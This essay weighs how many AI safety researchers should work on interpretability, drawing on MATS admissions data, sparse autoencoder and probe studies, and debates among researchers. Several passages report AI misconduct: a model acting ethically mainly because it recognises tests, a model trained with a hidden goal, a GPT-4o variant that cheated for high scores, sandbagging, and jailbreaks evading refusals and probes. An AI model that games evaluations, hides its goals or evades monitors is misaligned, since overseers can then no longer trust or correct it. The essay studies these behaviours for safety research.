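Much of the work Charbel-Raphaël recommended instead was meant to help governments and the public. He wanted technical people to work on auditing, licensing and monitoring, build benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, and write definitions that policymakers could use. He also called for frightening demonstrations, better public explanation, and a scientific panel like the one on climate change. Within technical research, he liked adversarial training, which attacks a model during training so that it learns to resist. He also wanted developers to keep models reasoning in readable English,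 so that nobody would need to look inside them. His overall plan was to slow AI down by building a safety culture, then reconsider in a couple of decades.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that two of the objections in "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" apply to any method of building aligned models. These are that interpretability could also help people build more capable AI, and that a model trained against an interpretability tool may learn to fool it. Shah suggested that the post should have been called something like "against almost every theory of impact of alignment".

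Shah's point limits what the critique implies for the 20% of technical researchers who work on interpretability. Someone who accepts those two objections has a reason to leave interpretability for governance, but not for another way of training safer models.

When Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his own post more than a year later, he thought he had probably been wrong that interpretability would do harm by speeding up AI development. He also thought "out of reach" was a little too strong for detecting deception. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and so had simple probes for sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. But he still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat the older methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. He thought the work he had recommended had done more for safety, though he has a stake in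 that judgment because he co-founded a French AI safety centre to pursue that work.

### Can anyone judge basic science in advance?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to the original post that new science shouldn't be judged by whether people can name its uses in advance. He said nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo thought interpretability was clearly the most promising way to reach a principled understanding of deep learning, and that this was enough to recommend it.

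Charbel-Raphaël answered that the argument proves too much. It does seem to apply equally to theoretical work on AI, whose uses nobody can foresee either, so it gives a newcomer no reason to choose one over the other. Another commenter thought that anyone who wants a theory of deep learning should work on one directly, and use interpretability to find facts that existing theories can't explain. Ngo doubted that the current mathematical theories would ever explain much about networks trained on real data.

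Shah's own defence was more practical. He saw his company's interpretability work mainly as a bet that it would give other safety methods something new to build on. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a judge decides between them. Interpretability might let each debater criticise what the other was thinking as well as what it wrote. Shah wasn't sure how much this would add to plain cross-examination, but any benefit would still add to the case for interpretability.

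Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, distinguished mechanistic interpretability from the broader field and thought it probably had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. Researchers would need to explain almost any randomly chosen part of a model so well that a model rebuilt from such explanations would perform as if it had been trained with 90% of the original computing power. He estimated that fully explaining a trillion-parameter model this way would take at least 200,000 pages. A well-known study of the neurons that detect curves in images had explained about half of the loss, the usual measure of a model's errors. Greenblatt estimated that this was equivalent to well under 10% of the original computing power.

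He was more hopeful about methods that start from a model's overall behaviour or its high-level concepts, because they can be useful without explaining everything. If he is right, an additional researcher contributes more by working on these methods than on reverse-engineering, unless the reverse-engineers are likely to finish.

A researcher who thought the critique was well argued but disagreed with it later wrote a reply. The researcher conceded that a network could in principle hide deception so well that nobody would ever find it, but argued that training doesn't produce just any possible network. Engineers verify real software even though no method works on every conceivable program, and they can tell whether a bridge will stand without studying the crystals in its steel. If networks also have separate levels, and deception happens at a high level, a monitor might need to follow only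 a few processes for each word the model writes.

The researcher didn't give any of these stories better than even odds, or claim that they made interpretability more important than coordination, testing or theory. The researcher used them only to show that some people should do fundamental interpretability research. Charbel-Raphaël had already agreed with that, so the exchange provides almost no evidence about how many people should do it.

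### Testing sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders were a popular research tool by 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, tested whether these could help with a task that people outside the field care about. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak.

The researchers expected the autoencoders to do well. An ordinary linear probe uses all of a model's activations at some point in the network, so it can learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features from an autoencoder should be less likely to learn those patterns, so it should work better on unfamiliar prompts.

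The team trained both kinds of probe on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts had jailbreaks attached, and some of the harmless ones only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set.

The ordinary probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

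The autoencoders also seemed to lose useful information. When the team trained a linear probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations, the score fell by less than 0.003 on familiar types of prompt but by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones.

The ordinary probe scored 0.999 on this test, so the autoencoders could at best have matched it. But they helped in a way the scores don't measure, by revealing that only the harmless examples contained questions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks, so the team cleaned the data first, which probably made the ordinary probe more reliable.

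In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders help in settings where detecting a concept is difficult. The autoencoders outperformed standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods didn't consistently improve results. Simple methods were also about as good at finding faults in datasets. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team described repeatedly believing promising results until they tried hard to find a strong alternative and the improvement disappeared.

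The two studies aren't independent, since Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. But they had invested in autoencoders and wanted them to succeed, which makes the negative results more convincing.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that one reason for the failures is that a tool can reproduce a model's activity fairly well and still describe it in the wrong terms. The paper tested four leading autoencoder designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them found only 7 to 9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data.

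Smith and colleagues concluded that the interpretability community was probably "somewhat over invested" in sparse autoencoders, and their team gave fundamental work on them a lower priority. Their conclusion is about how interpretability researchers divide their time. The method that beat the autoencoders, a linear probe, is also interpretability in the broad sense. The results give someone who is refining autoencoders a good reason to change projects, but they don't show that this person should move to AI control.

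In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) drew a wider conclusion, calling the field's returns "roughly nonexistent". They wrote that Google DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability, which overstates what the team had said, but autoencoders were only the last of their five examples. Another was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered to a model. In one test, the maps barely changed when researchers randomised some of the model's layers. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cited a months-long DeepMind study in which researchers found a group of neurons that seemed to handle a particular task in a model with 70 billion parameters. The explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

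They also argued more generally that an advanced model's parameters fill terabytes, too much to compress into an explanation short enough for a person to remember. If a paragraph could explain the model, the model could have been far smaller. A summary also leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a strong argument against hoping for a short and complete explanation, but a much weaker one against trying to learn only whether a model noticed that it was being tested.

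Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended representation engineering as an alternative. It finds and changes patterns across many neurons without tracing each step of the computation. Hendrycks has worked on it, so he isn't neutral either. Representation engineering also counts as interpretability under the broad definition. A reader could accept the whole essay and still want a fifth of technical researchers in interpretability, with most of them doing different work.

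### From full understanding to useful tools

Nanda's view has changed in a similar direction. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to see a low chance of interpretability being an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance of it being a "medium big deal". He no longer expects anyone to understand a model well enough to rule out deception. Wiblin summarised this by writing that the field's most ambitious vision "is probably dead".

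In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda criticises an argument he once believed, that only interpretability can reliably catch a deceptive AI because the AI would find it much harder to fake its thoughts than its behaviour. He argues that researchers can easily miss things inside a model too. He doubts that either interpretability or studying behaviour will give anything like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe from superintelligent AI without a major breakthrough. He would use both, because they may fail in different ways, but interpretability probably wouldn't be his first choice for the first very powerful systems. Monitoring a model's written reasoning looks to him like an easier gain.

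That is striking coming from the person who has trained so many of the field's newcomers. It suggests that a newcomer with no strong preference should look at monitoring first, though it doesn't mean interpretability has little value.

In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends that researchers start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Researchers can also follow their curiosity, but the team tries to check after about two weeks whether the work is leading anywhere. It cites its own autoencoder research as a warning. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how well autoencoders reproduced a model's activations, and learned little about whether they were useful.

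The post also argues that an additional interpretability researcher is more likely to make a difference by working on safety-relevant tasks in modern models. The team expects curiosity-driven basic science to have more people than its value justifies, because many researchers find it the most appealing. They found it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded.

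Arb Research estimates that about three times as many people work on reverse-engineering as on pragmatic interpretability. As a rough check, if the two deserved equal weight, the next person would add about three times as much in pragmatic interpretability. The next person would add more in reverse-engineering only if it deserved more than about three times the weight.

Some people defend ambitious interpretability. One commenter pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone restricted themselves to plans that would work within ten years. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues more specifically that ambitious interpretability might one day guarantee that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs,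 while pragmatic interpretability seems only to strengthen existing plans. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also defends the ambitious goal. The company, whose business depends on tools for designing AI systems intentionally, is confident that such tools can exist but treats the timing as an open question.

A critic writing in 2026 worried that the pragmatic standard would slowly drive out work aimed at understanding models. Studying a model's internals takes more resources than testing its behaviour, but under this standard it has to outperform less demanding methods on the measures used to judge them. The critic expected the surviving projects to be those that improved some metric, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. One example was a method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. Its developers warned that the descriptions may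 include things that aren't in the activations, so the method could raise a safety score while giving a false account of what the model was thinking.

Google DeepMind has a partial answer, because the task itself can test understanding. For example, researchers can try to find a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop the model from deceiving. The team also wants part of the field to keep doing open-ended science. Still, a score is easier to show to a manager than an insight, so the critic's worry about what gets rewarded seems reasonable.

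The pragmatic turn also makes the headcounts harder to interpret. An interpretability researcher who spends a year helping to test models before release is doing evaluation work, but the staff tables still list that person under interpretability. Some of the shift that critics want could therefore happen without anyone changing jobs.

### What has worked

The best example comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour in the existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at noticing tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey found a pattern in the model's activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time.

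Subtracting the pattern might have directly made the model behave worse, if the pattern also contained something related to good behaviour. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it important to check. If the 8% is real, the case counts against Charbel-Raphaël's claim that people can do better without interpretability. The usual alternative is to write more realistic tests, which is very difficult when the model can recognise text written by an AI. Google DeepMind couldn't think of another method it expected to work better.

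The case offers less support for a much larger field. Lindsey's team has five people. The pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite all the work on them. The team has also helped audit a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. These researchers could examine models that most newcomers will never have access to, so adding a hundred people outside the company wouldn't produce 20 times as many results like this.

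Another Anthropic group, led by Sam Marks, trained a hidden goal into a language model and tested whether several teams of auditors could find it. Only some of the teams had a sparse autoencoder. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that most teams eventually found the goal and that one with an autoencoder won. A member of the winning team in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work.

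The auditors' task is close to what safety researchers would want to do with a real model. But the auditors also had a dataset with some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions were essentially clever text searches. Google DeepMind admired the experiment but thought it very unclear whether those solutions would work on a model that had developed a hidden goal by itself. There were also few teams, so one team may have been quick simply because it was skilled.

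A commenter replying to Charbel-Raphaël gave an example in which nobody had planted a goal in the model. OpenAI researchers studied a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat to get high scores. It showed no misalignment on their main behavioural measure, but a sparse autoencoder feature associated with a toxic persona was more active than in the original model. The sparse autoencoder detected something the main test had missed, though a more active feature doesn't show that the model would have done harm.

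Probes may have the widest use. A jailbreak often gets a model to help with a harmful request even though the model still represents the request as harmful. A probe can read that information and flag the request. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that probes are cheap enough to run every time someone uses a model. A monitor as expensive as the model would double the bill. He also cited work by Hoagy Cunningham at Anthropic, which found that probes work well on frontier models, including for requests about serious biological weapons and cybercrime.

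The near-perfect score in the Google DeepMind test overstates how much safety probes provide. People have spent years attacking models' refusals, but they have had little opportunity to attack probes. Nanda said the crucial question is how well probes work once people try to defeat them. Answering it will take researchers who are good at breaking systems, so some of the most useful work on probes, interpretability's most practical tool, may be robustness research.

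### Who uses the results?

A field can also justify its size by helping people outside it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that this should be one of the main tests of interpretability research. They call research actionable if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose other than interpretability. The best work describes the action precisely and shows that it helps. In one of their examples, researchers worked out which demonstrations were making a robot's training worse, and got the best results yet using only a third of the original data.

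They admit that such cases are a small part of the literature. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work wasn't actionable enough. The share in the whole field could be higher, since people who submit to such a workshop presumably think their work is actionable. But a paper counted even if only one reviewer complained.

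Orgad and colleagues mostly blame incentives. A new method can get published without anyone showing it is useful, and reviewers may dismiss a useful application as mere engineering. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. That makes the Sonnet 4.5 result look like an exception, though an important one. Adding researchers won't help much if they face the same incentives.

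An older study found more influence, at least within research on language processing. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) analysed citations among 185,384 papers and surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. They defined interpretability research very broadly, to include any work that aims at a deeper understanding of language models or methods. Most citations to these papers seemed to come from outside the category. Among respondents who worked on other things, 60% said this research had given them ideas.

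The most influential papers on other subjects cited interpretability research but were not driven by it. Most survey respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. They considered it important for work on reasoning and bias, while 31% thought it unimportant for engineering large language models.

Mosbach and colleagues found in a survey that people who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. They suggest that insiders may know the field better, or that outsiders may mostly read its best papers. Both explanations matter to a newcomer, who is more likely to write an average paper than a famous one. But the survey was about progress in language processing, much of which makes AI more capable, and a paper can speed up that progress without making anybody safer.

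### Worth doing, but does it need more people?

In surveys, specialists usually rate how valuable an area is. In the language-processing survey, 133 of 138 respondents called interpretability and analysis research important, but nobody asked them whether it needed more researchers, or what those researchers should give up to do it. The 2025 expert survey on AI reliability and security has a similar limit, because an area could top its ranking even if it already had all the people it could use.

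People who have commented on the number of interpretability researchers don't divide neatly into supporters and critics of the research. Ngo, who gave the strongest defence of it in 2023, added that people were probably giving it too much weight, judging by how many junior researchers had chosen it. He agreed with Charbel-Raphaël on that point, though he had just rejected his reasoning.

Nanda and Hendrycks both expect the ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability to fail, but they draw different conclusions about how much to invest in the field. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that it should get fewer resources, though they wouldn't stop all of the work. Nanda asked 80,000 Hours listeners not to conclude that they should massively scale down investment. He thinks the field's useful work doesn't depend on the ambitious version succeeding.

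Nanda has the better argument about the people already in the field. They know how to work with a model's internals and can apply that skill to monitoring and testing without first learning another subject. The argument is weaker for newcomers, who don't have that skill yet and could learn to build evaluations or control experiments instead.

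## Does interpretability take people away from other safety work?

Interpretability probably takes some people from other safety work, but nobody has measured how many. Many recruits would otherwise have been working in an ordinary technology job, studying, or doing similar research with less help. Interpretability competes more directly with other safety areas for training places and experienced supervisors, whom employers find much harder to hire than junior researchers.

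### What fellows would otherwise have done

MATS asked the fellows in its winter 2023-24 cohort what they would most likely have done that winter if the programme hadn't existed. Of the fellows, 24% said they would have done alignment research without a mentor, and 13% said they would have done it with one. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes.

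According to MATS's summary of the results, fellows could give several answers, although the question asked for the category that fitted best. If each fellow picked one, 37% (about 23 of the 63) would have done alignment research anyway. If some picked both kinds of research, the share could be as low as 24%. It could also be higher than 37%, because the four answers above leave out 29% of the cohort, some of whom may have had other safety work in mind. One fellow would have gone to the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme that ran in Berkeley the same winter.

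MATS had asked its summer 2023 fellows a similar question, and they could give more than one answer. Half said they would have done independent research, 46% would have studied on their own, and 41% would have worked at a technology company. The independent research would not necessarily have been about safety. One fellow would have been writing a thesis in pure mathematics, and another would have helped make AI more capable.

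We can't work out the displacement rate for interpretability from these surveys, because they cover fellows in every subject. By Kidd's count, about 28 of the 63 winter fellows worked on interpretability. Anywhere from none to all of the 23 fellows who would have done alignment research anyway could be among those 28, so the share for interpretability fellows could be anything from 0 to 82%.

Alignment research includes interpretability, so a fellow who would otherwise have spent the winter studying sparse autoencoders at home was not drawn away from other safety work such as control. If the interpretability fellows were typical of the cohort and 37% is the right total, at most 37% of them were displaced from other safety work. That is a little below the 44% at which recruitment starts to do net harm if interpretability deserves a tenth of the field's weight. But the question covered only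 one winter, and someone who would have spent it at a software company might have joined a control team the following year.

There is some evidence that interpretability brings in new people. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda writes that some applicants he rejected enjoyed the interpretability task so much that they decided to pursue a research career. PIBBSS, a fellowship for interdisciplinary AI safety research, reported that its 2024 programme helped several early-to-mid-career researchers move into AI safety, and some of the resulting work was in mechanistic interpretability. Neither source gives the number of people who stayed, and both come from people describing their own programmes.

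### Competition for training places

The MATS survey compared the programme with no programme. Someone who thinks MATS trains too many interpretability researchers would compare it with a MATS that has more mentors in other subjects. A commenter on the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* who works in AI policy wanted something like this, with many more mentors in governance.

On that comparison, interpretability does displace other work. For winter 2024-25, the 87 people who applied to be MATS mentors asked for 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have room for about 80. Most of these prospective mentors worked on other subjects, so a place that went to an interpretability fellow was usually one that a prospective mentor outside interpretability also wanted. This is true even if the fellow would otherwise have worked outside AI safety.

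However, an AI control applicant whom MATS turns down may still become a control researcher, either through another fellowship or by learning the same things more slowly alone. The loss to control research is then whatever difference the MATS fellowship would have made.

Governance had a different problem, a shortage of mentors. In summer 2023 MATS approached seven governance and strategy researchers, and only one was interested in mentoring. It tried again that winter with little success. For the following two cohorts it contacted 25 people and heard from seven more who were interested. MATS thought other fellowships were already making good use of the available mentors. Accepting fewer interpretability fellows would have done little for governance while so few people could supervise the replacements.

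### Could the same people do other safety work?

Control research loses little if someone who joins an interpretability team would have been mediocre at control. The most detailed evidence on this comes from MATS admissions for summer 2026. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups streams by subject and estimates how much each of five scores affected an applicant's chance of making a stream's ranked list. A coefficient of zero means the score made no difference, given the other four.

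| Score | Interpretability | Control and oversight | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.16 | +0.15 | −0.11 |
| Research skills | +0.81 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Machine learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.31 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | +0.46 | −0.43 |

Converted to odds, these coefficients mean that an interpretability applicant who scored one standard deviation higher in mathematics had about three times the odds of making a list. In control, the same difference raised the odds by only about 16%. Scoring one standard deviation higher in software engineering raised the odds by 9% in interpretability and 63% in control.

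The table gives mathematics a slightly positive weight for control, but the text below it describes that weight as strongly negative. A strongly negative weight would put the mathematicians who like interpretability at a disadvantage in control. If the table is right, their mathematics doesn't help them much, but they could still get into control by being good engineers.

MATS produced the analysis, which has no named author, in May 2026 from its own admissions data, and warns against over-interpreting a single cohort. Only 325 of the 604 interpretability applicants had complete scores, and at most 41 of them made a list. The analysis gives no margins of error for its coefficients, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. A language model graded the applicants, and the scores were standardised separately for each subject, which makes comparisons between subjects less reliable. The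 analysis also doesn't include Nanda's stream.

Streams within a subject also differ. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports that Arthur Conmy's interpretability stream tended to rank applicants higher if they had lower mathematics scores. However, the stream's list had only eight people, and mathematics may have helped them get onto it.

A bigger problem is that mentors may select for things that don't matter much. In three earlier cohorts, information from the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows. Results on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were essentially unrelated to those ratings. Control mentors might therefore do just as well with mathematicians, even if they prefer software engineers. The regression is fair evidence that mentors in the two areas look for somewhat different people,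 but much weaker evidence that those people couldn't do each other's work.

Applicants certainly behave as if they could do several kinds of work. MATS's *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* covers 1,059 people who applied to streams, and 56% of them applied to six or more. On that total, at least 244 of the 604 interpretability applicants (40%) must also have applied to capability evaluations, which is a safer minimum than the 499 implied by the 804 people counted in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

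Many of them also accept a place that wasn't their first choice. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* found that of the 108 people who accepted a place, 37% went to their first choice and 61% to one of their top three. Some of the others hadn't submitted a list of preferences, and a person's fourth choice may be in the same subject as their first. But it seems unlikely that most interpretability applicants would refuse to do anything else.

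Nanda may be an exception, because he seems to choose people whom the rest of MATS would have missed. The programme's central filter rejected 14 of his 23 trainees in the ordinary admissions process. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, eight of those 14 still made a stream's ranked list, about the same proportion as among the nine who passed the filter. Most of the eight were probably on Nanda's own list. If so, he gave places to people who would otherwise have had none at MATS that summer, and did not take them from other mentors.

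The filter's formula may explain part of this. Mathematics made up only 7% of an applicant's overall score, compared with 10.5% for software engineering and 17.5% for machine learning engineering. A good mathematician with little engineering experience could fail the filter before an interpretability mentor saw the application. This is only a guess, though, because there were so few trainees.

### What employers are short of

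In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders, about whom the field needed to hire. Kidd described the results to The Cognitive Revolution using three types of researcher. **Connectors** link theory to experiments and start new lines of research. **Iterators** advance an existing line of research, mostly by running experiments, and Kidd named Nanda as an example. **Amplifiers** manage people and projects, which lets a team grow.

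Safety teams at the big AI companies mostly wanted experienced iterators, because they had long lists of experiments to run. Organisations with fewer than ten staff also wanted iterators, since the founder usually had plenty of ideas. Those with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most. Hardly anyone wanted connectors without an excellent record, though many newcomers hoped to become connectors.

MATS found that most employers wanted iterators, and interpretability's short experiments seem like good practice for becoming one. This counts somewhat against the view that interpretability trains too many researchers. However, MATS sorted its findings by type of researcher and type of organisation, so they don't show whether employers wanted iterators for interpretability or for other work.

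One reader of the interviews wrote that if 100 people already do interpretability, they have probably made most of the easy discoveries. Someone who had worked on the interviews replied that each research agenda could probably absorb more than 100 iterators if there were enough managers, and that in mechanistic interpretability, five iterators with one amplifier and one connector would achieve more than 30 iterators alone. These numbers are judgements, but they suggest that a field can have too many people of one type and too few of another.

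Another reader pointed out that MATS had only asked existing organisations, and compared this to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The same bias affects comparisons between research areas. AI control had 11 people in McAleese's count, so it has few hiring managers to interview, and its needs would barely show up in the results even if it needed 50 more researchers.

John Teichman carried out another 23 interviews for MATS in late 2025. By then, many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but organisations didn't have enough senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organisations tended to hire people who could work almost independently from the start, even when they had money for more staff. Some larger organisations, however, had room to grow but were held back by internal headcount limits. Teichman calls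 the report a synthesis of impressions, and it doesn't break down its findings by research area.

Kidd gave similar examples. Someone on Anthropic's alignment science team, which was tripling in size each year, had 18 people reporting to them. Hiring managers told MATS that they had money and a clear need for staff, but applicants weren't good enough. Interpretability has the same problem. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team described managers as its most important hire and expected a shortage of managers to limit its growth.

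### Moving juniors or moving mentors

When supervisors are scarce, persuading one to switch areas could do more to shift people in the short run than persuading many juniors. Suppose AI control has three supervisors, each with five juniors and no room for more. If 20 juniors leave interpretability for control, nobody there can supervise them. If one interpretability supervisor moves instead, control can take five more juniors, while interpretability loses five places.

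Mentors are also the people who lose most by switching, because they have spent years learning one subject. An interpretability mentor who moved to control might need a year to catch up before contributing much. Their time is also limited. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would slow down their own projects.

The shortage is also less severe in fellowships than in permanent jobs. Mentors asked MATS for 223 fellows, far more than it could pay for. A programme can therefore change its mix of subjects by picking different mentors, without anyone changing fields. But ten weeks of supervision doesn't give a fellow a job, and the employers Teichman spoke to would still hire only those who needed little help.

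Juniors' choice of field matters in the longer run because some of them become supervisors. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, an interpretability organisation, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, both went through MATS and now lead their own streams there. In winter 2023-24, MATS had about 28 fellows in interpretability and 11 in oversight and control. If similar proportions of each group stayed and became mentors, that cohort would produce more than twice as many new supervisors in interpretability as in oversight and control. So the loss to control when a newcomer picks interpretability today may be very small this year but larger in five years.

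### What AI agents change

AI coding agents could make it easier for researchers to move between areas. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that agents would lower the minimum technical skill a researcher needs, and that the main shortage would then be in management. He expected amplifiers, who are strong managers, to be the most sought-after type of researcher within a year or two. If an agent can write the code for an AI control experiment, a mathematician from interpretability has less to learn before running one.

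Teichman's interviews suggest that experienced engineers get much more out of coding agents than juniors do, because they notice when the code is badly designed. Juniors often accept what the agent gives them and end up with software that someone has to rewrite. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with good judgement about what to research.

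Kidd and Teichman can both be right. Writing the code is getting easier, so more people can start a project in an unfamiliar area, but it still takes experience to tell whether the result is any good. The skills that distinguish control applicants from interpretability applicants on paper would then matter less, and supervisors, who have that experience, would be even scarcer.

These forecasts could be wrong. Teichman told a reader that nobody had explicitly checked how well the 2024 interviews had predicted demand, though the three types still seemed to hold up. The main change he had noticed was more interest in connectors, whom few organisations had wanted to hire in 2024. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more everyday experiments.

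### Researchers who have moved

Some interpretability researchers have already applied their skills to other safety work. Joseph Bloom was a fellow of Nanda's in winter 2023-24 and used to maintain TransformerLens, a popular software package for studying a model's internals. Bloom now heads the model transparency team at the UK's AI Security Institute. The team recently published research on detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Critics of interpretability want more work like this, and Bloom didn't have to abandon the subject to do it, since the institute's description of the job still includes interpretability alongside monitoring and the risk of losing control of AI.

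Paul Christiano made a bigger change by leaving the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mechanistic explanations of networks, to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. He was already one of the best-known people in the field, so his move is weak evidence of what a typical fellow could do.

Organisations can change direction as well. In a 2024 comment on the MATS retrospective, Nanda listed Apollo Research among the main places outside the big companies to do mechanistic interpretability. By January 2026, Kidd was naming it as a source of evaluations mentors. The same people may not have switched, since an organisation can also change its focus by replacing staff. Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn is better evidence that researchers switch, because Nanda's existing team took on the new work.

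These examples show that experienced people can apply interpretability skills to testing and monitoring, but not how often this happens or how much they have to relearn. Nanda wrote in the same comment that fellows often, but not always, want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS. The programme's staff similarly had the impression that fellows liked the idea of working for a government institute or an evaluations organisation, but would rather carry on with their own research.

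It would help to know where interpretability fellows were working a few years later. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, but the results aren't divided by research area, and people with successful careers were probably more likely to reply. When respondents said how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV and a reference should be useful in any area of safety. The skills may be more specific to interpretability if respondents meant training sparse autoencoders rather than designing experiments.

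Jay Bailey took part in Nanda's training in winter 2022-23. He didn't get into the in-person phase, but he said the training had helped him work out whether he wanted a long-term career in mechanistic interpretability and how else he might contribute. If most people try the field for five weeks and then make an informed choice, the training takes very little time away from other safety work.

### Too many researchers of every kind?

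Some people think AI safety has a larger imbalance between research and other work than between interpretability and other research. A former participant in a selective fellowship for school students argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the field trains too many researchers in general, and too few organisers, managers and policy staff. By the writer's count, only three of more than 20 full-time fellowships were for people who didn't want to do research. All three accepted fewer than 2% of applicants. In a survey of 25 leaders in the effective altruism movement, the skills most in demand were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement.

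The writer's main worry was that research fellowships have become the normal way into every other job in the field. People who now do policy or run organisations often had to prove themselves as researchers first, so they may be doing what they are second best at. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might have been outstanding at government work. If this is right, moving people from interpretability to control would not reduce the most serious shortage.

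A commenter who had done a lot of hiring disagreed about managers. If those were the only options, the commenter would hire a researcher who had moved into management over a business school graduate who had discovered AI safety later. The commenter thought researchers could learn to manage people well enough, but didn't think a manager could learn enough of the technical side to set good priorities. A former civil servant agreed, having once tried to teach mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out.

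That is a good reason to recruit managers of research teams from among researchers, and interpretability trains plenty of researchers. It applies much less to press officers or event organisers. Organisations in the 2024 MATS interviews often hired successful amplifiers who had little background in AI safety, so filling these jobs needn't take anyone away from research.

Admissions to MATS also suggest that interpretability isn't what keeps people out of policy. For summer 2026, 17 of the 445 applicants who selected the policy and strategy track (3.8%) received an offer. In the empirical track, which includes interpretability, the rate was 6.4%. Some people selected both tracks, and their offers could have come from either. But most of the people who selected policy would have been turned away even if nobody had applied to do interpretability.

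## How have mentors and training programmes responded?

In 2024 MATS decided it was training too many people in mechanistic interpretability and cut the subject's share of its places. Several well-known mentors have since shifted their teaching, mostly towards problems that matter directly for safety. Few of them tell newcomers to leave the subject, and some still recruit for the older goal of understanding a model completely.

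### MATS changes its mix

The winter 2023-24 MATS fellows presented their research over two days, and interpretability talks filled the whole first day. In its review of that cohort, MATS called mechanistic interpretability "relatively over-represented". It planned to reduce the subject's share of the next programme and include more work on evaluations, oversight and control.

MATS thinks of its mentors as a portfolio of bets, so the value of another mentor depends on who is already there. The review didn't argue that interpretability had failed. MATS also worried that it could unintentionally change what the field worked on, because one cohort of about 60 fellows was equal to about 12% of the field's roughly 500 technical researchers.

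As a rough calculation, suppose that 20% of those 500 researchers work on interpretability, and that MATS adds four cohorts of 60 people who all stay in their subjects. Interpretability's share of the field would rise to about 28% if 44% of the fellows work on it, as in winter 2023-24, but only to about 21% if 23% do, as in the cohort a year later. The real difference would be smaller, because other people join and leave the field and some fellows would have entered it anyway, but even half that difference would be a large effect for one organisation's choice of mentors to have.

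MATS also considers whether a mentor could find good students without its help. The programme might add little for a researcher who already gets recruits from universities. This probably counts against some interpretability mentors, because the subject is popular in academia, and in favour of control mentors, whose field has a much smaller academic following.

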